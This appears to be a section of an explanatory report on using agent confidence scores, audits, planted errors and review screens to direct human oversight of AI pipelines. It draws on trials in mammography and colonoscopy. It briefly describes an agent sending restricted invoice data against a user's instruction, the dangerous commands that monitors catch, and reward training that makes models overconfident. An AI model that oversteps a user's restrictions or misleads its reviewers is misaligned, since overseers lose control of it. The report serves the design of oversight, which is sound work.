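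Much of the improvement on recorded runs may come from simple clues. A predictor that used only the step number and the length of the agent's output reached an AUROC of 0.79–0.86, matching or beating the trained confidence in two of the three environments. After Hathidara removed the effect of these clues, the trained confidence still scored 0.63–0.81, so it reflected more than these clues. In live runs, it mainly distinguished tasks the agent could do from tasks it couldn't, and was worse at telling successful from failed attempts at the same task. Such a score could help decide which tasks need supervision, but would be less useful for choosing between two finished attempts at the same task.

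### What breaks calibration?

New kinds of task can break calibration even when discrimination stays the same. Suppose the pipeline starts reading papers with unusual tables, and the share of wrong claims rises from 5% to 20%. If right and wrong claims each keep the same spread of scores as before, the third score in the first table keeps its AUROC of 0.82. But claims given 80% would now be right only about 46% of the time, and those given 98.75% about 94% of the time. *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents* (2026) points to existing methods for correcting this kind of shift. These methods assume that errors have become more common without changing in character, which may not hold for unfamiliar tables.

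Replacing or updating the model can make an old correction harmful. Lin and colleagues repeated their question-answering test with Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was right more often than Qwen2.5-32B (72% against 66%) but had about twice the calibration error. In the early steps, Qwen's forecasts were too low and Gemini's were about 25 points too high. A correction fitted to Qwen's early forecasts would have raised Gemini's further. Two versions of one model may differ less than these two, but a developer can't know that without testing on new held-out cases.

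Training can also reward a model for sounding sure. Many reasoning models learn by reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. A guess with a 10% chance of being right then earns 0.1 on average, while admitting uncertainty earns nothing. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) reports that this kind of training makes calibration worse, and proposes subtracting a penalty based on the Brier score:

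reward = y − (c − y)²

With this rule, the same guess earns an average of −0.63 if the model gives it 90% confidence and 0.01 if it gives it 10%. Models trained this way became better calibrated. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) compared several reward schemes and found that rewarding only correctness produced the most overconfident models.

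Very rare errors leave too little data to test high confidence scores. If a reviewer checks 300 claims and finds no errors, the true error rate could plausibly be as high as 1%. To support a stated confidence of 99.9%, the reviewer would need about 3,000 correct claims in a row. At five minutes each, that is 250 hours of checking, and an update to the model during that time could make the earlier results outdated.

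## Which cases should go to a human reviewer?

Even a mediocre confidence score can help allocate a reviewer's time, but low confidence alone doesn't make a case worth reviewing. An error may hardly matter, the reviewer may be no better than the agent at judging the case, or hundreds of more urgent cases may be waiting.

### When is a review worth its cost?

Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, worked out the classic rule for when a pattern-recognition system should classify an item and when it should reject it, leaving it for someone else to handle. The system rejects an item whenever the probability of an error exceeds a fixed threshold. If the probabilities are right, no other rule achieves the same error rate with fewer rejections. When an error carries a loss of L and a rejection carries a loss of k, the best threshold is k/L.

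That rule assumes that checks always find errors. A reviewer with a catch rate of H prevents an average loss of only pHL, so a review is worthwhile when

pHL > k

Suppose a review takes five minutes and an error that reaches readers takes 500 minutes to fix. A reviewer who catches 80% of errors should see claims with more than a 1.25% chance of being wrong, because 5 ÷ (0.8 × 500) = 0.0125. If the reviewer catches only 20%, the threshold rises to 5%. A less effective reviewer should see fewer claims, because more of the reviews would be wasted.

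False alarms also raise the threshold. If the reviewer wrongly holds back 2% of correct claims and each takes 50 minutes to sort out, the average review takes about one minute longer. The threshold for the better reviewer then rises from 1.25% to about 1.5%.

Chow's result also depends on accurate probabilities. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that a single threshold no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimates contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class of item. In the running example, the extractor might be well calibrated on printed tables but overconfident on scanned ones, where 6% of the figures it gives a 1% chance of error are wrong. A 1.25% threshold would let all of these figures through, so scans would need a threshold below 1% to send them to the reviewer.

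### Learning to defer

Chow's rule depends only on how likely the machine is to be wrong. In 2018, Madras and colleagues argued that a system should also take into account how well the person would do, and proposed learning to defer. In its basic form, the system estimates how likely the model and the person each are to be right about a case, then gives the case to the one more likely to be right.

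The same idea applies to checking claims, because reviewers catch errors in some claims more often than in others. Suppose a figure from a smudged scan has a 30% chance of being wrong, but the reviewer would see the same smudge and catch only 10% of such errors. Another figure, from a clear table with an unusual layout, has a 10% chance of being wrong, and the reviewer would catch 90% of such errors. Ranking by confidence alone would put the smudged figure first, but reviewing 100 such figures would stop three errors, compared with nine for 100 figures from unusual tables.

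To learn these differences, a system needs records of how people handled past cases. Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024) point out in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* that methods for teams usually require every member's decision on every training case, a record few organisations have.

Alves and colleagues also disagree with a common way of training the model. Mozannar and Sontag argued in 2020 that the model should specialise in the cases it will keep, so training shouldn't penalise its mistakes on cases that go to people. Alves and colleagues object that such a model would be weakest on the cases meant for people, and would have to decide them whenever staff were absent. This is a strong objection for any pipeline that runs overnight or at weekends.

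### Dividing cases among a team

If one analyst were better than the model and all the other analysts at every kind of case, learning to defer would send that analyst everything when applied case by case. Alves and colleagues designed DeCCaF (deferral under cost and capacity constraints framework) to avoid this. It assigns a whole batch of cases together, such as one day's work. One model estimates the chance that an automatic decision would be right. Another estimates the chance that each person would be right, using past cases, each needing a judgement from only one person. A solver then searches for the best overall set of assignments that keeps everybody within their limit.

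The researchers tested DeCCaF on bank account applications that a screening model had flagged as possible fraud. Nine simulated analysts and an automatic classifier each handled about a tenth of the flagged applications. Across six scenarios that varied the number of flags and the costs of missed fraud and false alarms, DeCCaF reduced the cost of errors by an average of 8.4%. It clearly beat an earlier learning-to-defer method in five scenarios, but in the sixth it did no better than assigning cases at random.

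These gains are modest, and a formula generated the analysts' mistakes. DeCCaF also had difficulty predicting who would be right. In the two scenarios where false alarms carried the smallest penalty, its estimates were worse than chance at ranking the analysts' decisions by how likely they were to be right. The experiment fixed each analyst's share of the work in advance, so it tests how to divide cases among reviewers but not how many cases to send them.

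### How many claims should one reviewer see?

Suppose the research pipeline has no automated checkpoints, so all 50 of the day's wrong claims reach the review stage. Of these, 20 are among the 100 claims with the lowest confidence scores, and 45 are among the lowest 500. The reviewer has time to check about 100 claims properly and catches 80% of the wrong ones among them. Checking 500 would leave less than a minute for each, and the catch rate might fall to 20%.

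| Claims reviewed | Wrong claims among them | Catch rate | Wrong claims stopped | Wrong claims that get out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 least confident | 20 | 0.8 | 16 | 34 |
| 500 least confident | 45 | 0.2 | 9 | 41 |
| 100 at random | 5 | 0.8 | 4 | 46 |

Selecting claims by confidence score makes the reviewer four times as effective as selecting them at random, but only if the reviewer has time to review them properly. Reviewing 500 claims would stop more errors than reviewing 100 only if the reviewer still caught more than about 36% of the errors in them (16 ÷ 45).

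Applying the review rule to one claim at a time would miss this. The extra 400 claims contain 25 errors, or 6.25%, which is above the 5% threshold even for a reviewer with a catch rate of 0.2, so each extra review looks worthwhile. But hurrying through the extra claims also lowers the catch rate on the first 100, where the reviewer now catches four errors instead of 16. Because each added review takes attention from the others, a pipeline should set the number of reviews first, then choose the claims with the highest pHL.

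Making each check faster can help almost as much as improving the confidence score. If provenance links cut a check from five minutes to one, as guessed earlier, the reviewer could examine nearly 500 claims without hurrying. At a catch rate of 0.8, the reviewer would stop about 36 errors, compared with 40 in 100 reviews guided by a perfect confidence score.

### Fatigue during a session

A fixed daily limit ignores changes during the day. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, present FALCON, which decides whether to pass a case to a person based on both the case and how many the person has already handled that session. They train it by trial and error, rewarding correct decisions and penalising it when the person's share of the work goes outside a chosen range. It can therefore learn to handle a moderately hard case itself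 and save the person's attention for a harder one later.

FALCON assumes that a person's accuracy rises briefly as they warm up and then declines along an S-shaped curve. With one of the paper's example settings and a session of 100 cases, a person would start at 90% accuracy, peak at about 100% after five cases, fall to 85% after about 38 and level off near 70%. Only cases the person handles count towards the decline. The model allows no recovery until the next session, even if the person takes a break.

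In tests on four image collections, FALCON was more accurate than methods that ignore fatigue, however the work was divided between person and machine. But the people were simulated, and their accuracy followed the kind of curve FALCON had trained on. Their chance of making a mistake depended only on how many images they had already handled, not on how difficult the image was. FALCON also did best when the simulated person stayed above 80% accuracy throughout, so its advantage may not come only from tracking fatigue.

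Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, applied the same idea to an agent's actions. Turan collected 125 actions a coding agent might take, deliberately including many difficult ones. Of these, Turan labelled 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as actions to block. A guard made of simple rules and a language model gave each action a risk score and sent those that scored at or above a threshold to a reviewer.

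People may disagree about which actions are risky. To estimate how much, Turan had a language model label the actions while playing three reviewers, one cautious, one pragmatic and one strict about compliance. Their agreement was moderate, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.52 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The pragmatic reviewer called 87 actions safe and the cautious one 45. Disagreement this large makes it hard to say how good any guard is, because its score depends on whose labels the tester uses.

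Turan then simulated a reviewer whose catch rate after ℓ reviews was

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

Here C is the reviewer's capacity. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer makes no mistakes up to that point, then loses two percentage points with each further review until the catch rate reaches 20%. For three capacities, Turan looked for the share of actions that the guard should send for review to let the fewest dangerous ones through:

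| Reviewer's capacity | Best share to review | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through if all go to review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Sending everything to the reviewer was worse in all three cases. But no real reviewer took part, and Turan assumed the fatigue that produces this result. A model simulated the three raters, and Turan alone labelled the set. When the calculation left out fatigue, the policy with the lowest penalty was to send almost everything for review, because Turan had set the penalty for allowing the worst actions at 50 times the penalty for a false alarm.

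The figures of 64% and 72% would be poor targets for a real pipeline. Turan counted 83 of the 125 actions as dangerous, but most of a working agent's actions are harmless. A perfect catch rate at the start is also optimistic, since Anthropic's testers blocked only about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session. The study is still a reason to measure how catch rates change with workload in the pipeline itself.

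### A field test in breast screening

The strongest field test of using a score to allocate human review comes from breast cancer screening. In Europe, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to this standard procedure or to one supported by AI. In the AI-supported procedure, software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10 (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*). One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read the 7.2% that scored 10.

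A screening programme can't immediately count the cancers it misses, so the trial also followed the women to find interval cancers. These are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnose before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last one. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report this final result. The main findings from the two papers were:

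| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers detected per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| False positive rate | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening detected) | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Radiologists did 44.2% fewer readings and detected more cancers, with almost no change in false positives. The interval cancer result is less certain than the table suggests. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the groups is 0.65 to 1.18, so AI support could have done anything from reducing interval cancers by about a third to increasing them by nearly a fifth. The trial met its aim of ruling out an increase of 20% or more.

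The score probably does not account for all the extra detections. The software also marked suspicious areas on mammograms with scores of 8 or more, and the radiologists could see the scores while they read. The trial can't separate the effect of these aids from the effect of assigning a second reader.

The radiologists did not simply follow the software's score, although showing people a score could encourage automation bias. The software rated 1.2% of mammograms as extra high risk. Radiologists were told to recall these women for further tests unless the finding was obviously a false alarm, but they recalled only 38.9% of them. The increase in detection grew from 20% in an analysis of the first 80,000 women to 29% in the whole trial. Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists were learning to work with the software and perhaps trusting it more. If so, that trust didn't reduce detection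 during the 20 months of recruitment.

MASAI differs from most agent pipelines in that a person still read every mammogram. The equivalent in the research pipeline would be for one reviewer to check all 1,000 claims and a second to check the 72 with the highest risk. The trial therefore supports using a score to concentrate human effort, but it didn't test letting low-risk cases through with no human check.

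The radiologists also examined the original image, whereas someone reviewing an agent may see only its summary. The trial used one version of the software for one narrow task, and its results could later be checked against biopsies and a cancer registry. The operators of an agent pipeline may change its model every few months and never find out which of its claims were wrong.

### Errors that never reach a person

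The main weakness of confidence-based review is that it misses errors made with high confidence. In the worked example, reviewing the 100 claims with the lowest confidence leaves 30 of the 50 wrong claims unreviewed. Five of those 30 are in the most confident half of all claims. An extractor may assign as much confidence to a misreading of a clearly printed table as to a correct reading.

Breast screening shows how large this loss could be. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, the software version used in MASAI gave the top score to 87.1% of cancers found by screening. If radiologists had seen only mammograms with that score, they would have missed the other 12.9%.

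The same version gave the top score to only about 45% of interval cancers. Sending more cases to people helps only if they can detect the errors in them, and a person would not necessarily have found the remaining cancers. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists looked again at the mammograms of 119 women with interval cancers. Even with hindsight, they found no visible abnormality in 82, and the other 37 were potential misses.

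If the reviewer sees only doubtful claims, the pipeline's error log will also be biased. Every logged error will come from a doubtful claim, so confident claims will look safe even if some are wrong. Recalibrating the confidence score on the reviewed claims won't correct this, because they include no confident errors.

### Random audits of the automatic stream

A random audit closes this gap. Software picks a few claims at random from those that would go out without review, and a person checks them as carefully as any others. The choice must not depend on confidence, or the audit would miss the same errors as the routing.

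If a reviewer would find errors in a share q of the claims in the automatic stream, the chance of finding none in n random claims is (1 − q)ⁿ. With n = 300 and q = 1%, that chance is about 5%. An audit of 300 claims that finds no errors therefore gives 95% confidence that q is below about 1%. At 900 claims a day, a rate of 1% would still mean nine errors a day that a reviewer could have found.

The auditor can miss errors too, so q is the true error rate multiplied by the catch rate. If an auditor who catches 80% of errors finds none in 300 claims, the true rate is probably below 1.25%. The audit is still enough to decide whether to review more claims, without estimating p and H separately, provided that reviewers would be as careful with the extra claims as the auditor was. The rule pHL > k is the same as pH > k/L, and pH is the share of audited claims in which the auditor finds an error.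 With a loss of 500 minutes and a review time of five minutes, reviewing more of the stream is worthwhile if the auditor finds errors in more than 1% of audited claims.

In the worked example, the stream has an error rate of 3.3% (30 wrong claims in 900). An audit of 300 claims would include about ten wrong ones, and the auditor would find about eight of them. That would show that the stream isn't safe to ignore, but it would only give an average error rate. Errors may be much more common in one kind of document, so it makes sense to take extra samples from new sources and high-stakes claims, and to correct for the extra sampling when estimating the overall rate.

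Audits take some of the reviewer's time. If ten of the 100 daily reviews went to random claims, the reviewer would catch between one and two fewer errors a day, and auditing 300 claims would take 30 working days. A team might therefore audit more heavily in the first days after a model update.

Seeded faults show how many known errors a reviewer catches, which audits do not. Randomly chosen cases can also help measure reviewers fairly. Alves and colleagues warn that routing could make the most skilled analyst look worse than the others by assigning them all the hardest cases. They suggest periodically giving everyone some random cases, which would also provide fresh data for updating the routing.

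### Combining confidence with other signals

Confidence helps estimate only one of the three quantities in pHL. *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, an opinion article in The Business Times by an executive at the database company MongoDB, recommends that banks also consider the effect on customers, the value at risk and whether an action is reversible. As a practical reason to be selective, it cites a McKinsey finding that human oversight made up 70–75% of the variable running costs of one bank's customer-service agent.

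The review rule provides a way to combine these factors. The figures below are invented, with losses and savings in minutes:

| Claim | Chance of error (p) | Catch rate (H) | Loss (L) | Expected saving (pHL) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor background figure from a hard-to-read table | 20% | 0.8 | 50 | 8 |
| Recommended drug dose with high confidence | 1% | 0.8 | 10,000 | 80 |
| Figure that two extractors read differently | 50% | 0.9 | 500 | 225 |
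| Claim with no link to its source | 20% | 0.1 | 500 | 10 |

Each of these four cases would justify a five-minute review. A reviewer with time for only two should check the disputed figure and the drug dose, even though the dose has the highest confidence. The missing link affects the catch rate as well as the chance of error, because the reviewer has nothing to compare the claim with. The pipeline should return that claim to the agent for a source before sending it to review. With a link, the catch rate might rise to 0.8 and the expected saving to 80 minutes.

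Reversibility mainly affects the loss. If someone can restore an edited file from an earlier version, an error does little harm as long as somebody notices it in time, and a person can review the edit afterwards. A payment or an email to a customer is harder to undo, so a person has to review it first.

Disagreement between checkers can reveal errors that a single confidence score misses. In the ScreenTrustCAD study, described in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's score was high enough, the case went to a joint discussion even if neither radiologist had selected it. Another trial, described in *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening*, invited women for an MRI if radiologists had cleared their mammograms but their AI scores were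 in the top 6.9%. The idea transfers easily to agents, since a second checker can flag doubtful claims that would otherwise pass.

A simple way to use several signals is to send a claim to a person if any signal flags it, but the workload grows quickly. Five unrelated signals that each flag 5% of claims would together flag about 23%, or 226 claims a day, when the reviewer can check only 100. Ranking all claims by expected saving and reviewing the top 100 keeps the total within the limit. Audited claims can help set the signals' weights because they show how often each combination of signals accompanies a real error, including among high-confidence claims.

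Ranking becomes unreliable when the potential loss is very large. If an error would waste 500,000 minutes of work, a reviewer with a catch rate of 0.8 should see any case with more than a 1 in 80,000 chance of being wrong. Showing that a confidence score can identify cases safer than that would take about 240,000 audited cases without an error. Few pipelines will ever have that much evidence, so cases with this much at stake should go to a person whatever their confidence score.

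## What keeps people attentive to the few cases they still see?

Checkers and routing leave the reviewer in the running example with about 100 cases a day. Examining them properly still takes attention and skill, and the defences can weaken both. A good checker makes the remaining errors rarer, and people miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. Reviewers may also trust work more once it has passed a check, and get less practice at finding errors.

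### Rare errors are easier to miss

In 2005, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner tested how well people find a target in a picture when most pictures don't contain one. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the pictures contained one, but 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. Later studies also found it in trained radiologists and airport security staff.

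The vigilance decrement is a separate problem from the low-prevalence effect. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that vigilance experiments use signals that disappear, whereas a medical image stays in view until the radiologist moves on. A claim waiting for review also stays on the screen, so the low-prevalence effect is the closer comparison, although reading a sentence is quite different from searching a picture.

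Researchers disagree about why people miss rare targets. People may stop searching sooner, or need more evidence before they report a target. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tested 60 people and attributed most of the misses to wandering attention.

The checker in an earlier example stopped 80% of the wrong claims, so only about 1% of the claims that passed were wrong. If a reviewer read every claim that passed and missed 20% of the errors, 4% of the original errors would get through. If the reviewer's miss rate doubled to 40% because errors were rarer, 8% would get through. That is still much better than the 20% that would get through if the reviewer worked without the checker.

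A checker that catches a share c of errors does more harm than good only if it multiplies the reviewer's miss rate by more than 1/(1 − c), which is five here. In the 2005 experiment, the miss rate rose about fourfold, but only after targets had become 50 times rarer. Adding the checker is therefore still worthwhile, but it helps less than its catch rate suggests.

Routing, by contrast, makes errors more common in the reviewer's queue. In the earlier example, 20 of the 100 lowest-confidence claims were wrong, four times the rate among all claims. A reviewer who finds an error in one case out of five has a good reason to keep looking. But if a checker has already removed most of the doubtful claims, errors become rare again.

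### Does working with AI erode skill?

The most direct evidence on skill loss comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors use a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. Software can mark suspicious spots on the video. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies that 19 doctors at four Polish centres performed without this software in the three months before the centres introduced it and in the three months after. All the doctors were experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each.

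Before they had AI software, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies. Afterwards, the rate was 22.4% in the 648 colonoscopies they did without it, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

The study was observational, so something other than AI may have caused the fall. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, lists general trends over time, a different mix of patients and seasonal variation as possible explanations. Patients in the later period were slightly younger, which would lower detection, and more of them were men, which would raise it. The fall remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex. But their measure of "exposure to AI" records only whether a colonoscopy was before or after the software was introduced, so it would also capture any other change at that time. The average number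 of advanced adenomas per colonoscopy hardly changed (0.062 before and 0.063 after), although such adenomas were too rare to support a firm conclusion.

In a letter about the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) accept the result but suggest that doctors may have shifted their effort from spotting polyps to other parts of the examination, such as exposing the whole bowel wall. They call this "skill reallocation" and consider it harmful only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills that doctors need when the software is off or wrong. The study didn't measure whether anything else improved. In their reply, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori describe their study as hypothesis-generating. They also point out that if using AI makes doctors worse at working without it, trials that compare the same doctors with and without AI will overstate its benefit.

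A later Norwegian trial found no clear loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies: before they had AI, while they used it and after they stopped. The trial counted the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm:

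| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's results changed significantly between the first and last phases, but the 95% interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall of about five percentage points. Three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase, so the trial could easily have missed a modest change in that group.

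Both studies may be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped completely. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may fade once the software is gone. A loss that faded quickly would look more like reduced attention than lost skill. The experienced Norwegian doctors also found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it much.

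### Trust in work that has passed a check

Eye tracking provides some evidence that people search less when software is searching too. In another letter about the Polish study, Levartovsky and Kopylov cite an experiment by Troya and colleagues. When the software was on, doctors' eyes travelled a shorter distance over the bowel wall, and the doctors mistook normal tissue for polyps more often. Levartovsky and Kopylov conclude that doctors wait for the software's marks instead of searching systematically. The shorter distance could also mean that the marks made the search more efficient, but that wouldn't explain the extra mistakes.

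Something similar may happen with code. Mitchell and colleagues cite a study in which experienced developers supervising coding agents assumed that code was correct if it passed its unit tests (small automatic tests of individual parts). Neither study directly tests the effect of a "passed" label, which would require showing reviewers the same work with and without the label and comparing how many errors they catch.

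Some extra trust is reasonable, because a claim that passes a good check is more likely to be right. But reviewers may assume the check covered more than it did, which is another reason for a verification status to record what the check covered.

Trust can also build up over time. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) describes his own research, in which people who received direct answers from an AI system came to rely on it more. When the system later gave wrong guidance, they were worse at detecting even obvious errors.

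Mitchell and colleagues warn that careless approval could eventually affect the agents themselves. If developers train agents on reviewers' approvals, and tired reviewers approve whatever reads smoothly, training will reward confident summaries that are easy to skim, which would make careful review even less likely. Mitchell and colleagues present this as a risk and don't show that it has happened.

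### Planting known errors

Most attempts to reduce the low-prevalence effect have failed. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists several that failed, including making people wait before answering and showing them which parts of a picture they hadn't looked at. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies and only one helped. It added bursts of searches with frequent targets and feedback, but it also increased false alarms.

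Becker and colleagues instead spread the extra targets through the work, much like seeded faults. In their first experiment, 102 students looked for a T among L shapes in 250 searches, 10% of which contained one. Adding 50 searches that always contained a T, with feedback after each, improved detection of the other Ts. False alarms stayed below 2.2%, but the task was so clear-cut that students had little reason to raise any.

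In the second experiment, 160 people looked for either a T or an O. When all the planted targets were the same letter, people got no better at finding the other one. Eye tracking in a third experiment may explain this, because people looked first at shapes that resembled the letter planted most often. A reviewer who sees only planted errors in numbers may therefore get no better at noticing an overstated conclusion.

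In a fourth experiment, planted targets helped even without feedback, probably because they made targets seem more common. Feedback still improved accuracy overall, and Becker and colleagues recommend it.

Airports have planted faults in real work for years. Threat Image Projection inserts a fake image of a weapon into the X-ray of a passenger's bag and immediately shows the security officer whether they spotted it. In the United States, officers whose monthly score falls too low must take remedial training. Becker and colleagues cite research that found detection improved at airports that adopted the system compared with those that did not, and that staff found the work more engaging. However, airports that adopt it may differ in other ways, and the American performance data are secret.

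Planted errors also use up review capacity. In the eye-tracking experiment, which had one planted target for every three real searches, detection of the real targets rose from 68.0% to 75.6%. At the same ratio, 25 of the reviewer's 100 daily cases would be planted errors. The reviewer would examine a quarter fewer real claims and catch fewer real errors in total (0.75 × 75.6% ≈ 57%, compared with 68%). The loss would be smaller if the pipeline dropped the 25 claims least likely to be wrong.

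Measuring the catch rate requires far fewer planted errors. Five a day would provide 100 in 20 working days, enough to estimate a catch rate of 80% to within about eight percentage points.

Reviewers may learn to recognise planted errors and then score well on them while missing real ones. The best defence is probably to plant real mistakes that random audits found in the pipeline's earlier output. Software also has to remove every planted error after the review, or a missed one could reach readers.

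Mitchell and colleagues add that such tests are a form of workplace surveillance, and that managers could use the scores to judge employees' performance. In American Banker's *Another potential AI problem*, the consultant Leigh Coney suggests sharing the results anonymously with the whole team. This would protect individuals but hide which reviewer needs a break.

### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

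Mitchell and colleagues also propose that reviewers record their own judgement before they see the agent's, to prevent anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. They draw on a 2021 study by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, which found that making people think before they accept AI advice can reduce over-reliance. The study also suggests that people may dislike such systems.

In the research pipeline, the reviewer could see the table and the question "How far did symptoms fall?", but not the extractor's answer of 21%. The reviewer would type 12, and a program would flag the mismatch. Bainbridge's operators could write down a reading without noticing that it was wrong, but this check doesn't rely on the reviewer to notice the error. If a provenance link opens the right part of the paper, this should take little longer than an ordinary check. The method suits small questions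 with short answers, because judging a whole report or a large code change this way would mean redoing most of the work.

Changing the question may also help. Becker and colleagues describe an experiment by Taylor and colleagues, who asked people which item in a picture looked most like the target instead of whether the target was there. The low-prevalence effect disappeared. In an airport, though, screeners would have to treat something in every bag as suspect. When people in another study also had to decide whether the item they had chosen was a target, the effect returned.

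The idea may work better for claims, because a reviewer can settle doubts by opening the source. The pipeline could require reviewers to pick the most doubtful claim in each batch of ten and check its source. Checking all ten sources would take 50 minutes. This would need its own test, since reviewers might be poor at guessing which claims are wrong.

### What should the review screen show?

An explanation can make a reviewer more or less careful. According to Spatola, research at Stanford found that explanations reduce over-reliance only if using them is easier than doing the task unaided and people have a reason to check. A 2023 study by Vasconcelos and colleagues also supports the view that explanations help when they make checking easier. If the extractor's explanation is "identified the main result in the treatment group", the reviewer still has to find the table, whereas a highlighted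 table cell lets the reviewer see the 12% at once.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) presents a screen for approving an agent's actions. In its main example, a user asks an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals from some invoices. The agent copies the full invoice rows into a file called `report.csv`, then asks for permission to send the file to the auditor. The auditor is an approved recipient and the filename looks ordinary, so nothing in the request shows that the file contains the full rows.

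Their design follows four principles:

- Show the user's original restriction word for word.
- Show the exact action, file and recipient from the system's own record, not the agent's description.
- State the combined effect of this action and the relevant earlier steps.
- Link each statement to the events behind it, and show any gaps in the evidence.

For the invoice request, the screen would show that the agent built the attachment from raw invoice rows and that approval would send it to the auditor. It would not label this a violation, because the reviewer has to judge that. To produce this explanation, software tracks which files the agent used to make each new file. If any of them contained restricted data, the software treats the new file as possibly containing it too.

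Hossain and colleagues tested the design with 80 volunteers, 20 for each of four screens. Each person judged 12 requests, half of which broke the user's restrictions:

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
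| Details, restriction and log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised by consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Organising it by consequence seemed to help further, but the adjusted difference from the log was 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse, so it may not have helped. When violations depended on several earlier steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each screen.

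The test can't show whether the consequence screen keeps people attentive to rare errors, because half of the requests were unsafe. If only one request in 1,000 were unsafe and people behaved as they did in the study, the screen would stop about 0.3 more unsafe requests than the short description for every 1,000 requests reviewed. People would also refuse about 58 more legitimate requests and spend nearly five more hours reviewing. In practice, they would probably refuse fewer requests of both kinds once they learned how rare the unsafe ones were. The screen therefore makes most sense for actions that could do serious damage.

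A consequence statement can also create the misplaced trust it should prevent. In a separate test, the software behind the screen correctly flagged 107 of 120 violations, missed seven and reported that it lacked the evidence to judge the other six. Because the screen showed nothing wrong, reviewers might approve a violation that the software missed. Hossain and colleagues recommend testing whether people notice deliberately incorrect summaries. They cite a study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues in which an interface helped people find agents' errors faster but also gave them false confidence.

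### Work rules for reviewers

Mitchell and colleagues recommend combining changes to the interface with rules about how people work. Their paper argues for these measures but doesn't test them. Some have evidence from people supervising agents, while others rest on research in other settings:

| Proposal | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Run automatic checks before human review | Anthropic's classifier blocked far more dangerous commands than people did |
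| Design screens that direct attention | The test by Hossain and colleagues favoured a consequence screen, but with wide uncertainty |
| Plant known errors | Anthropic planted one command per tester to measure scrutiny, but did not test whether planting improves it |
| Watch for faster reviews or fewer objections | Yu and colleagues found fewer objections to agents' code over time, but better code could explain this |
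| Record a judgement before seeing the AI's | Research on other kinds of AI advice |
| Rotate reviewers and enforce breaks | Mainly older research on fatigue and monitoring |
| Use reviewers who gain nothing from approval | Mainly arguments about incentives |

Reviewers who know their review times are tracked can leave a page open without reading it. Counting how often they open the source may be more useful, because the check requires opening it, but they can fake that too.

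Rotating reviewers brings in people who haven't yet grown used to the agent being right. Coney suggests rotating reviews between teams and appointing a different "AI skeptic" each week to look for mistakes that others missed. But a new reviewer knows less about the errors a particular pipeline tends to make. A short list of recent mistakes at each handover would help, although it might draw attention away from new kinds of error.

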